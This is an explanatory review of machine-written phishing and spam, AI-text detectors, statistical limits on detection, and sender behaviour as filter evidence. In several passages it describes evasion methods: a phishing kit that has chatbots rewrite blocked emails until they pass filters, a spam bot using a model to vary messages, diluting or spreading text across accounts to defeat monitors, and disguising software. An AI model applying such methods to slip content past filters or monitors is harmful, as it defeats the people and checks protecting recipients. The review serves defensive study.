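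Yahoo's filter also flagged 58% to 66% of legitimate emails written by a language model, which makes its phishing detection less impressive. All of the phishing was machine-written, so the test doesn't show whether Gmail and Outlook would have stopped the same messages written by a person.

Opara and colleagues then built their own detector from 60 stylistic features, including the number of imperative verbs, the density of clauses and the use of first-person pronouns. It reached 96% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99. This is the XGBoost detector in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where its MCC was 0.15 to 0.23 on phishing from the six language models. On balanced data, 96% accuracy normally corresponds to an MCC of about 0.92.

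The small dataset, all of it from one language model, is surely part of the explanation. The detector may also have learned to recognize machine writing instead of phishing. Teesside University describes the method as analyzing the "writing fingerprint" of AI-generated and human-generated text. A detector that had learned to tell the two apart would also flag harmless machine-written mail, which would fit the detector's low MCC on DeepSeek's set.

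Detectors can sometimes catch machine-written phishing without being trained on it. In its review of earlier work, *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* describes a detector trained only on older phishing and harmless mail. On 333 machine-written emails aimed at particular people, it reached an F1 score of 91%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that are phishing. This result supports the finding that detectors can still recognize phishing when the author changes, although the dataset is again small.

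In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models write spear phishing emails, which are phishing emails tailored to their targets. They divided 101 volunteers, mostly students and researchers, into four groups and counted how many clicked a link. The click rate was 12% for adapted ordinary spam, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that a language model researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for such emails with some human editing.

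The groups had only about 25 people each. The machine-written emails were far from generic because they referred to the recipient's own work, while the spam was not personalized. The gap between 12% and 54% therefore reflects targeting as well as wording. Still, the figures suggest that readers won't reliably catch what a filter misses.

Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, how likely each of 381 emails was to be suspicious. It flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. The wording of the question seems to matter. In a preliminary test with 20 emails, language models detected more phishing when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked to describe its intention. Heiding and colleagues write that the more pointed question did not increase false positives, but they also report that one model, Mistral, flagged many legitimate emails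 when asked it.

Claude caught all 301 machine-written phishing emails and all nine written by human experts, so fluent machine writing did not hide phishing from this model. It missed only ordinary phishing, catching 81% of 53 emails from databases and an inbox. GPT-4o, a model of the same generation, showed the opposite pattern when given the same emails and the same question. It caught 69% of the ordinary phishing but between 2% and 50% of the machine-written phishing, depending on the set.

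The absence of false positives is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. Larger tests have produced false positives. Hakim and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, caught 84% of phishing while flagging 0.2% of harmless mail. Another open model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged 6% to 8% of harmless mail at its standard cutoff.

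Claude could also see the sender's address, and when asked to explain its suspicions, it often cited the address or other details about the sender. But an address helps only if the model knows what it should be. Liu and colleagues tested a detector built on GPT-4 that caught all 334 machine-written phishing emails in one collection but only 14% of 1,000 in another. They attribute some of its errors to addresses that merely looked plausible. For example, GPT-4 could accept a message about a robotics conference from humanrobot.com when the conference's real domain was humanrobotinteraction.org.

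Liu and colleagues' own detector, PiMRef, extracts the organization that an email claims to represent and compares the sender's domain with a list of that organization's real domains. They trained it only on conventional email, but it caught 84% to 90% of the phishing in four machine-written collections, almost as much as the 91% to 93% it caught of ordinary phishing. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless mail in the main test.

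In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, however, PiMRef's MCC was between -0.02 and 0.16 on phishing from the six language models. The most likely reason is that the benchmark consists mainly of text, and PiMRef needs a real sender address to make its comparison. It also needs the email to claim an identity. In one of the four collections, Liu and colleagues counted only the 2,529 of 8,308 emails that imitated a real organization.

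## How much real spam is machine-written, and what generic wording costs the sender

Researchers generated most of the machine-written phishing in the detector tests. How much those tests matter in practice depends partly on how often real senders use language models. This is hard to measure because nobody can be certain who or what wrote a given spam email. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) gives the first large-scale estimate. The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks, studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected.

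### Estimating the machine-written share

Hao and colleagues ran three authorship detectors on the emails and checked how often the detectors were wrong. Spam sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was almost certainly written by people, so they treated any of it that a detector labeled machine-written as a false positive. To measure how often the detectors missed machine-written emails, they tested the detectors on a varied set of emails they had generated with language models.

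The two error rates show how to read a detector's count. Suppose a detector labels a share $q$ of all emails as machine-written, and that it does so for a share $t$ of the emails that really are machine-written and a share $f$ of those that are not. If the true machine-written share is $p$, then

$$q = tp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

A detector with very few false positives will usually undercount machine-written email. For example, a hypothetical detector that recognizes 80% of machine-written emails and mislabels 1% of human ones would flag 41% of the mail when the true share was 51%. Hao and colleagues based their estimate on the most precise of their three detectors, and concluded that language models had written at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise in their data for April 2025. All three detectors flagged a steadily rising share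 after ChatGPT's release.

The method assumes that the false positive rate on human writing has not changed since 2022. If people have since started to write more like language models, some of the later detections are false positives. Such errors could hardly explain a rise to 51%, but a few percentage points would be a large part of the 14%.

Barracuda, in an article that SmarterMSP republished, attributes the much lower second figure to the precision that business email compromise requires, since it typically asks one senior person for a money transfer. The messages may also be too short to classify reliably. An email like "Joe, are you available for something urgent?" contains very little text for an authorship detector to analyze, so the true share could be well above 14%.

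Senders mostly used the models to polish their emails and to produce many versions of each. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes the lead author, Wei Hao, as saying that attackers were improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". Most of the machine-written emails still relied on urgency and pressure, which differs from the evasion experiments. Chen and colleagues found that the detector Phishing V3 depends on urgent wording and explicit requests, so an email that a sender had only polished would still contain much of the evidence it uses.

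Barracuda also reports that the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones. The comparison is partly circular because authorship detectors tend to flag smooth, predictable wording, so a clumsy machine-written email is more likely to be counted as human-written.

Sending many versions of a message may do more to get it past a filter than polishing the wording does. A filter can easily block a message it has already seen, and Jorgensen and colleagues stressed that retraining against added words works best when the same words recur. Columbia's account describes the versions as A/B testing, in which a sender tries several wordings to see which does best.

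### Mail that a filter had already caught

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) measures how much senders use language models. Its most important limit for the question of camouflage is that Barracuda had caught every email in the study, so it can't show whether using language models helps senders evade filters. The title is misleading, because the text correctly places the machine-written majority in the junk folder.

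We can't tell from the 51% figure alone how much of all spam is machine-written, because it covers only the spam that filters caught. Suppose a filter catches 90% of all spam, whoever wrote it. Then 51% of the spam that gets through is machine-written too. But if the filter catches 90% of human-written spam and only 50% of machine-written spam, the caught spam would still be 51% machine-written if machines wrote about 65% of the spam sent. In that case, about 90% of the spam that reached people's inboxes would be machine-written.

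Hao's remark to Wang that better writing "makes spam harder to detect" is therefore a reasonable guess, not a finding of the study. Barracuda makes a similar claim, but it sells email security and so has a commercial interest in making it. The data show that this company's filters, at least, catch a great deal of machine-written spam.

ITPro's more recent article *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports that, according to research by the software company Kaseya, malicious emails are now machine-written by default. This fits the upward trend, but it is a vendor's description of the market, not an estimate comparable to the 51%.

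### Two tools that write their own messages

Reports on individual spam tools come closer to showing what gets through. *AkiraBot*, published in April 2025 by SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm, describes a program that advertised a dubious search-ranking service through the contact forms and chat windows of small business websites. An OpenAI model filled out a template with a short description of each business, so no two messages were the same. The program targeted more than 420,000 sites. Its logs from January 2025 record over 80,000 successes and about 11,000 failures.

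It's unclear how much the wording contributed to these impressive numbers. They come from the program's own logs, which presumably count a message as successful once the site accepts it, whether or not anyone read it. The developer also worked hard to make the traffic look like it came from ordinary visitors and to get past tests meant to keep bots out. SentinelLABS says only that the model-written text "likely" helps with spam filters, because it removes the fixed template that a filter could match. Its researchers considered the advertised web addresses easiest to block, even though the program kept switching between them. OpenAI disabled the key the program used to access its model.

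The second case is a phishing kit that sells for $6,000. It tests each email against spam filters and has a chatbot rewrite the blocked ones until they pass, according to *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026). The research came from Varonis Threat Labs. Varonis sells its own email filter, which it promotes in *AI-Powered Phishing Is Outpacing Traditional Defenses* by arguing that traditional tools can't cope with newer phishing.

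If the kit works as described, its users can test messages against filters before sending them, which made filters much easier to fool in Lowd and Meek's study. But the description doesn't establish how often the kit succeeds. A message that passes the filters a sender can test may still be caught at a company whose filter uses the company's records of who normally writes to whom.

The kit also removes patterns typical of machine writing. If many senders adopt such tools, authorship detectors will miss more of their mail, and estimates like the 51% will fall further below the true share.

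### What generic wording costs the sender

An email that gets past the spam filter helps its sender only if the reader then does what it asks. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) measured how often 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, clicked on phishing emails sent as part of its regular phishing training. They arranged for the university's spam filter to let the emails through, so filtering did not affect the click rates.

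One of the two generic emails was a password-reset notice based on a template from earlier trainings. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a staff survey. The personalized emails drew on public information about each recipient. Language models wrote most of them automatically, and a researcher wrote 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
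| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, machine-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized, machine-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the third row, which is the share of emails sent. The other rates in the table are shares of emails delivered, so 10.4% is the comparable figure.)

The machine-written generic email did no better than the old template. The comparison used only one message of each kind, on different topics, so it isn't a clean test of fluency. But it suggests that a language model adds little over a competently written template when the message contains nothing specific to the reader.

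Personalized emails had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones, but this difference overstates the effect of personalization. Only employees with some public information online could receive a personalized email, while most of the generic emails went to employees with none, who clicked less in general, perhaps because more of their accounts were dormant. To allow a fairer comparison, Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. The generic column here combines the two generic emails.

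| Public information about the recipient | Personalized by a model | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| All three groups | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| None | not sent | 3.6% |

In this comparison, personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, a difference so large that it would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The machine-written generic email alone got 18 clicks from 264 people in these groups (6.8%). Compared with that email, personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5, and the difference is not statistically significant.

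Oddly, personalization had almost no effect on the people about whom the most was known. Czybik and colleagues think the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details. Their measurements only weakly support this, since the median email reused 17% of the profile's words in this group and 18% in the other two. Perhaps people with a large public presence are used to flattering invitations from strangers. The human-written emails show that the models could have done much better.

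These rates probably understate the danger, because the university had told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers used small language models that ran on their own hardware. Heiding and colleagues found a far larger gap between ordinary spam and personalized emails.

### Whether attackers still need generic wording

A sender's overall click rate is the share of messages that pass the filter multiplied by the share of readers who then click. At click rates of 5.9% for generic emails and 10.4% for personalized ones, generic wording would get more clicks only if personalized emails passed the filter less than 57% as often as generic ones.

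When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails against the university's commercial spam filter and its wider security system, these flagged 1 of 3,949. The result is striking, but I'd be careful about attributing it to the prose.

The links led to a harmless training page, so a link scanner had nothing malicious to find. There was no comparison with crude phishing from the same servers. Czybik and colleagues also note that the sender names recurred across the campaign and would have been a reliable signal once someone noticed them.

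Still, personalized text has no obvious disadvantage against a filter based on wording. An invitation to a conference in the recipient's own field is specific to that person, but academics receive such emails all the time. Personalized text may even do better than generic text, because spammers can now easily automate the search for many of the innocent personal words that Graham thought they could never learn, such as the terms of a recipient's work. In the university experiment, the research and writing cost less than $0.03 per email. A batch of 1,000 personalized emails would therefore cost less than $30 and bring in about 45 more clicks than generic ones, or less than 70 cents per extra click. The researcher who wrote emails by hand spent about half an hour of skilled work per click.

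Real attackers seem to have been slow to exploit this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used language models to rate emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports. The models rated only 8.6% of the real spear phishing as personalized, compared with 75% to 92% of the emails that three language models wrote from social media data. The paper concludes that the generated emails' advantage came mainly from this personal context, not from fluency alone. But a collection of reported phishing has the same weakness as Barracuda's junk mail, because people are less likely to suspect and report a well-personalized email.

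Criminal services now sell personalization as well. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) describes one that writes a different lure for each victim and costs between $600 and $1,500. The growth figure in the title comes from Huntress, another security vendor. The service also gets around multi-factor authentication, so its growth is weak evidence of how much the wording helps.

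Generic messages will probably remain common where senders can't find information to personalize them. Czybik and colleagues found no public information for 3,731 of the 7,741 employees, or 48%. The generic emails to this group still got 112 clicks, and an attacker may need only one to get into an organization's network.

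## Whether fluent machine text can be recognised by its statistics

Predictable wording helps a message blend in with ordinary text, but it can also reveal that a language model wrote the message. A monitor could then flag fluent phishing as machine-written, even if the content looked harmless. The best detectors of machine-written text are now very accurate on long, unedited text but less reliable on short or edited text. Machine authorship is also becoming a poor indicator of harm, because more honest people are writing with language models.

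### Why smooth text can be a clue

A language model writes by choosing among likely next words, so its text tends to contain fewer surprises than human prose. The simplest detectors measure how surprising a text is to a model, a quantity called perplexity. According to *Detecting the Machine* (2026), older models such as GPT-2 assign lower perplexity to machine-written text than to human-written text, because their training data overlaps with that of newer models. A detector can therefore flag text whose perplexity falls below a threshold, without training on labeled examples.

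Other detectors use each word's rank in a language model's list of predicted next words. After "please find the invoice", a model might rank "attached" first and "underneath" several hundredth. If nearly every word in a text ranks close to the top, a model probably wrote it.

A detector that relied on low perplexity alone would also flag form letters and other formulaic human writing. Binoculars, a widely used detector, partly corrects for this by using two language models. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) describes it as comparing how improbable the actual words are under one model with how improbable the other model's predictions are under that same model. A low ratio of the first quantity to the second suggests machine authorship. An unusual topic raises both quantities, so the ratio changes less than perplexity does.

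Machine text tends to be more regular than human text, and an ordinary file compressor can measure the difference. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compressed human and machine texts of about 480 words with gzip, and the machine texts shrank more on average. The gap widened after about 20 sentences because only the machine texts kept becoming more compressible. The difference was smaller in social media posts.

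Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero rely on classifiers trained on human and machine text. These classifiers can use any pattern that separates the two, including patterns unrelated to predictability.

### Accuracy and false accusations

The best recent results come from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a prompt, each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the study's authors works at Pangram Labs, but the Google model did about as well as Pangram.

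Public datasets can end up in a model's training data, so Desai and colleagues also tried 1,000 news articles published after all the models' release dates. Gemini flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram had labeled human. Some of the flagged articles may have been machine-written, since nobody knows for certain who wrote them.

Smaller tests give similar results but weaker evidence. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of 1%.

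Academic detectors do far worse on informal writing. For *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) collected comments from Reddit and YouTube, and presented the results at ICWSM, a conference on social media research. They assumed that people had written essentially all the comments from 2019, when language models could not yet produce such text in quantity, and counted any that a detector flagged as false positives. The rates on three Reddit forums were:

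| Detector | Democrats | Republicans | BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 72.9% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 21.4% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% |
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 8.7% |

Dutta and colleagues set RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to flag 1% of human text in the detectors' original test data. The same settings flagged 9% to 18% of human text on Reddit. The phishing detectors whose thresholds came from 2002 email had the same problem with newer mail.

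Dutta and colleagues conclude that the detectors flag liberal comments more often than conservative ones and may disadvantage Black users. The table supports this only for some detectors. Ghostbuster flagged Republicans more often than Democrats, and both Ghostbuster and RAIDAR flagged BlackPeopleTwitter the least. The evidence is more consistent for YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people. All three detectors for which a comparison is available flagged these comments more often than others on the same news channels. Ghostbuster flagged 27% to 30% of them, compared with 17% to 21% of the others.

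The audit did not include Pangram or GPTZero, so it doesn't contradict the low rates that Desai and colleagues found. Its comments could also be as short as about 50 words, whereas the documents in their study averaged 751. But the choice of detector matters a great deal to the people whose writing is checked. Among 10,000 honest essays, a false positive rate of 0.01% would lead to one false accusation, and 15% would lead to 1,500.

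Even an accurate detector can lead to an unfair accusation if the writer used a model only to improve the wording. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. After a language model had polished the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after polishing were 80% and 49%. The flags correctly indicated model use, but the ideas and results were still the researchers' own. The model had also rewritten the prose more freely than a grammar check would, so these rates probably overstate the risk for someone who only corrects mistakes.

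Detectors disagree about such mixed cases partly because there is no settled definition of machine-written text. Some of the datasets that Desai and colleagues used counted a text as machine prose if a model had changed about 2% of its words. Under those definitions, even Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in their smaller sample, recognized only 81% of human texts that a model had written up or edited. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false positive rate was very low when only the label "AI" counted as a detection, but much higher when "mixed" counted too. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero and an older version of Pangram disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles, and in 108 of these only Pangram found machine writing.

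An accusation of using AI can harm a writer before the facts are known. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta magazine, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it, and many people ridiculed this method. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta's method was only a few months early, since newer models are much more accurate. They may be right, but even an accurate judgement about whether AI wrote the prose would not settle whether the writer had broken a rule.

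### A limit on what one text can reveal

Detection would become harder if machine text came to resemble human text more closely. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector could then do. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text. For machine text $M$ and human text $H$, it is

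$$\text{TV}(M,H)=\max_E\left|P_M(E)-P_H(E)\right|$$

where $E$ is any property that a text can have, however complicated. TV is therefore the largest difference in frequency that any yes-or-no test could find. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Being flagged by a given detector is one such property. A detector's true positive rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts. Averaging the highest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates gives the bound

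$$\text{AUC}\le \frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.5 + 0.1 - 0.005 = 0.595, which is only slightly better than chance (0.5).

The proof works for any two kinds of text, so it also covers camouflage. If forged account notices had exactly the same wording as real ones, TV would be 0 and no content monitor could have an AUC above 0.5. This generalizes the case where every word in a naive Bayes filter has a weight of 0.

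Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text to shrink as models improved, and estimated that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to human text than text from smaller ones. To make the calculation feasible, they divided the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only which group each word belonged to. This grouping discards most of the differences between texts, so the true TV could be much larger than their estimates.

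Results from 2026 suggest that current models' writing is still easy to tell from people's, at least in the long texts of the datasets tested. A detector that catches 97% of machine texts and flags 0.01% of human ones can exist only if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine and human text is at least about 0.97. TV could fall if someone trained a model specifically to imitate a group of writers, which Sadasivan and colleagues also considered. Developers could keep TV high with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices, but a sender could use a model without one.

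### Adding up many texts from one source

The bound applies to whatever the detector examines at one time. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, calls the result pessimistic because it does not account for text length or the number of texts available. Small differences add up if a monitor can examine many posts from one account.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, worked out how many texts this takes. For independent texts, the number needed to reach a given AUC grows in proportion to

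$$\frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\text{AUC}}$$

If the total variation distance between the two sources halves, distinguishing them takes four times as many texts. But as long as the distance is above 0, they can be told apart with enough texts.

Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of posts from human accounts and 12% of posts from machine accounts. A monitor can learn almost nothing from checking a single post for the phrase. In a random pair with one post of each kind, there is a 10.8% chance that only the machine post contains the phrase and an 8.8% chance that only the human post does. The other 80.4% are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is 0.108 + 0.402, or 0.51.

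If the monitor sees 2,000 independent posts from each account, the phrase should appear in about 200 human posts and 240 machine posts. These counts have standard deviations of only 13 to 15, so the machine account will nearly always have the higher count. The AUC is about 0.98.

This depends on the posts being independent and on the monitor knowing that they come from one source. The same phrase gives quite different results otherwise:

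| What the monitor sees from each source | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 post | 0.51 |
| 10 independent posts | 0.55 |
| 200 independent posts | 0.74 |
| 2,000 independent posts | 0.98 |
| 2,000 posts, made up of 20 messages copied 100 times each | 0.58 |
| 2,000 posts, where accounts of the same kind differ in their habits | 0.68 |

Copies add no new evidence about wording, so the fifth row is equivalent to 20 posts. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent texts and likewise found that a monitor needs more of them than it would if the texts were independent.

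The last row is a more serious problem for the argument. It assumes that each account has its own rate of using the phrase, and that these rates vary around 10% or 12% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Reading more posts gives a better estimate of an account's rate, but some people naturally use the phrase more than some machines do, so even an unlimited number of posts would leave the AUC at 0.68. Chakraborty and colleagues treat human writing as a single source, which avoids this difficulty. Real detectors can do much better because they combine many features, but only if those features together distinguish the machine from each individual person and not just from the average one.

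Li and colleagues allow for different human writers and ask how much editing would make machine text indistinguishable from the writing of one of them. In their model, the amount depends on how much more likely the machine is to choose any particular word than the most similar person is. If it is never more than twice as likely, replacing half the words can be enough to prevent detection, however long the text is. With less editing than that, detection can still be reliable if the text is long enough.

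Editing can defeat a detector well before this limit, because a few very unlikely words can outweigh the evidence from all the others. This is another form of dilution, in which human passages hide machine text. Li and colleagues limited how much any one word could count as evidence of human writing. When they replaced 20% of each machine text with randomly placed human passages, this cap raised Binoculars's detection rate by 27 percentage points at a target false positive rate of 5%.

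A source can also prevent pooling by spreading its posts over many accounts. If it divides 2,000 posts among 200 accounts, a monitor that judges each account separately has 10 posts to work with and an AUC of 0.55. To pool the posts, the monitor must first find out that the accounts belong together. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the developer behind 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but many unconnected people use each company's models, so identifying the developer from the wording may do little to link the accounts. Linking them usually requires evidence about their behavior.

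Chakraborty and colleagues report that a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it used two texts instead of one. Combining two independent scores that each have an AUC of 0.73 would normally give about 0.81, so something other than pooling probably contributed, such as the same texts recurring in different pairs.

### Classifying whole websites

Websites are a good practical test because one site usually contains many pages, and its address shows that they belong together. In *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025) ran Binoculars on at least 15 pages from each site and gave the spread of scores to a simple classifier. It sorted all 120 test sites correctly, even when the training and test sites came from different sources. It was less accurate in wider use, where it wrongly labeled 16 of 1,315 sites archived before ChatGPT existed as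 LLM-written.

The follow-up, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), tested a system of the same name on far more data. The test set had 10,000 sites from 2014 and 1,172 copies in which a language model had rewritten the main text from a short description. The system ignores text that recurs across a site and pages with little prose. With one page per site, it mislabeled 0.70% of the human sites as machine-written and missed 15.2% of the machine-written ones. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%.

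The lower false positive rate matters because most sites are still human-written. If models wrote 5% of sites, and a classifier with a 1% false positive rate caught all of them, about one in six of the sites it flagged would still be human-written. At a 0.12% rate, that would fall to about one in 45.

Most of the improvement came from the first five pages. Further pages probably helped less because the remaining errors tend to affect a whole site. For example, one of the mislabeled human sites hosts the Bible, which appears so often in training data that language models can predict its text very well. Adding more pages from that site would not correct the error.

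Pooling also fails if the detector no longer finds any difference on individual pages. In September 2026, the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder, and the detection system then missed all 67 sites that the researchers made with the new version. It also missed every site they generated with five recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Their pages had Binoculars scores typical of human writing, so averaging the scores of more pages still classifies the site as human-written.

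Pangram could still recognize the new text, however. It correctly classified all 660 of the new Wix blog posts in a sample, along with 660 pages from 2014. So the difference that Binoculars measures had disappeared, but the total variation distance was still large. The researchers kept using Binoculars because checking 100,000 sites costs about $300 with their system and would cost over $100,000 with Pangram. Since Binoculars can miss this newer text, their estimate that machine text dominates 20.9% of sites archived between January and July 2026 is a minimum.

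### From authorship to harm

Many of the machine-written sites in that survey belong to plumbers, clinics and other ordinary businesses. Others look more dubious. One group of 18 sites shares an advertising account, and each site credits all its articles to a single invented author. Another 32 sites run the same code and link to a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings. The shared account, code and links exposed these groups, whose wording alone would not have distinguished them from the ordinary businesses.

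Machine authorship is weaker evidence of bad intent when more honest people use language models. A naive Bayes filter could give machine authorship a weight, as it does words. If models wrote 51% of spam, the minimum that Hao and colleagues estimated, and only 5% of legitimate mail, that weight would be 2.3, the same as for a word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. If the share of legitimate mail written by models rose to 40%, the weight would fall to about 0.2. Above 51%, machine authorship would count slightly in a message's favor.

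These shares of legitimate mail are hypothetical, but honest use of machine text is growing in other kinds of writing. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of abstracts published from 2023 to 2025 and none from a decade earlier. The recent rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Some of the flagged abstracts may be false positives, since abstracts with more long and academic words scored higher, but few can have been written for a harmful purpose.

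A monitor that flags machine authorship would therefore stop more and more honest people, such as those who openly use a model to improve their English. It would also tend to miss senders who deliberately hide their use of a model. In the same study, both detectors missed nearly all machine text that had passed through commercial software designed to disguise it.

Detection also changes how people write. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) model a writer who decides how much work to give a language model and how much to edit the result. The writer cares about quality and effort, and faces a penalty if a detector finds too much of some feature, such as stock phrases.

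Under some conditions, the detector can encourage writers to use a language model. Suppose the model has better arguments than the writer but uses more stock phrases, and the writer also uses enough of them to be flagged. Without a detector, the writer might work alone to keep these phrases to a minimum. But if a detector forces the writer to edit them out either way, there is less reason to avoid using the model for its arguments. Harsher penalties don't remove this effect. It disappears if the writer cannot edit out the feature that triggers the detector, or if that feature improves the text.

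Detection can also make writing worse. People may add spelling mistakes if a detector penalizes polish. If editing takes too much effort, they may give up a model's help even where it would have improved the content. The analysis assumes that writers know exactly what will trigger the detector. They seldom do, though anyone who can run their text through a public detector can come close to knowing.

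In this model, a detector that penalizes a feature never makes that feature more common, even when use of language models goes up. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in computer science abstracts posted between 2013 and 2025. Far more style words rose and then fell in frequency between 2022 and 2025 than in any of the earlier three-year periods they examined. Writers may have been avoiding words that readers associate with AI, or newer language models may use those words less. The study does not separate the two explanations.

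## Sender and account behaviour as evidence, and how far it can be faked

Without reading a message, a mail filter can check the sender's record, the network the message came from and the time it arrived. Social platforms have similar evidence about accounts. Rewording a message changes none of this directly, but senders can fake behavior too, so the value of behavior as evidence depends largely on how much money and effort it takes to fake.

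### Filtering mail by its origin

Ramachandran and Feamster (2006) made an early version of this argument in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*. They reasoned that a spammer can rewrite a message with almost no effort, but needs more to change internet provider, network addresses or botnet (a group of infected computers under one controller). To study where spam came from, they registered a domain with no real users, so all the mail it received was spam. It collected over 10 million messages in about a year and a half.

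Most of the spam came from a few regions of the internet's address space. Individual addresses were harder to use as evidence because about three-quarters of the infected machines were active only once, for less than two minutes. A blacklist of known spammers' addresses may add such a machine only after it has stopped sending. Still, about 80% of the spam came from addresses already on at least one of eight blacklists.

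Some spammers were already faking their network location. They briefly claimed a block of internet addresses, often stolen, in the system that routes traffic, sent spam from it and withdrew the claim. According to NANOG slides on the research (NANOG is a forum for network operators), only about half of these addresses were on any blacklist. Only a small share of the spam was sent this way, probably because the method took more skill than renting a botnet.

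*Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that replaced the list of addresses with a classifier. SNARE scored senders on 13 features, including the distance between sender and recipient, the time of day and the number of other mail senders with nearby addresses. Some of these are available from the first packet of data, before the message arrives. Distance is useful because people write mostly to others in their own region, while a botnet sends mail everywhere. In a week of mail logged by the security company McAfee, 90% of the clearly legitimate messages traveled about 2,500 miles or less.

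SNARE detected about 70% of spam with a false positive rate below 0.3%. It was about as accurate as the blacklists of the time, and nobody had to maintain a list. However, the labels came from McAfee's own reputation scores, so the test partly measures agreement with an existing filter. SNARE could also block up to 3,000 of every million legitimate messages, which is too many for a filter used alone. Hao, Syed and colleagues proposed using it as a first pass before slower checks.

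### What each kind of evidence costs to fake

The costs vary widely. The table gives rough comparisons, not measured prices.

| Evidence | What a monitor can check | What faking it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sender history | Whether the recipient knows the address, and how people have treated its mail | Control of a trusted account, or months of harmless mail |
| Authentication | Whether the sender controls the domain in the address | Very little for a new domain, but a break-in for someone else's |
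| Network location | Where the message came from, and who else sends from there | Infected computers, or a service with a good reputation |
| Account age | When the account opened | Years of waiting, or the price of an old account |
| Follower links | Who follows whom | Little for links among one's own accounts, much more for links from real people |
| Timing | When and how fast an account acts | Almost no money, but slower activity |
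| Coordination | Whether accounts share equipment, habits or timing | Separate equipment and habits for every account |

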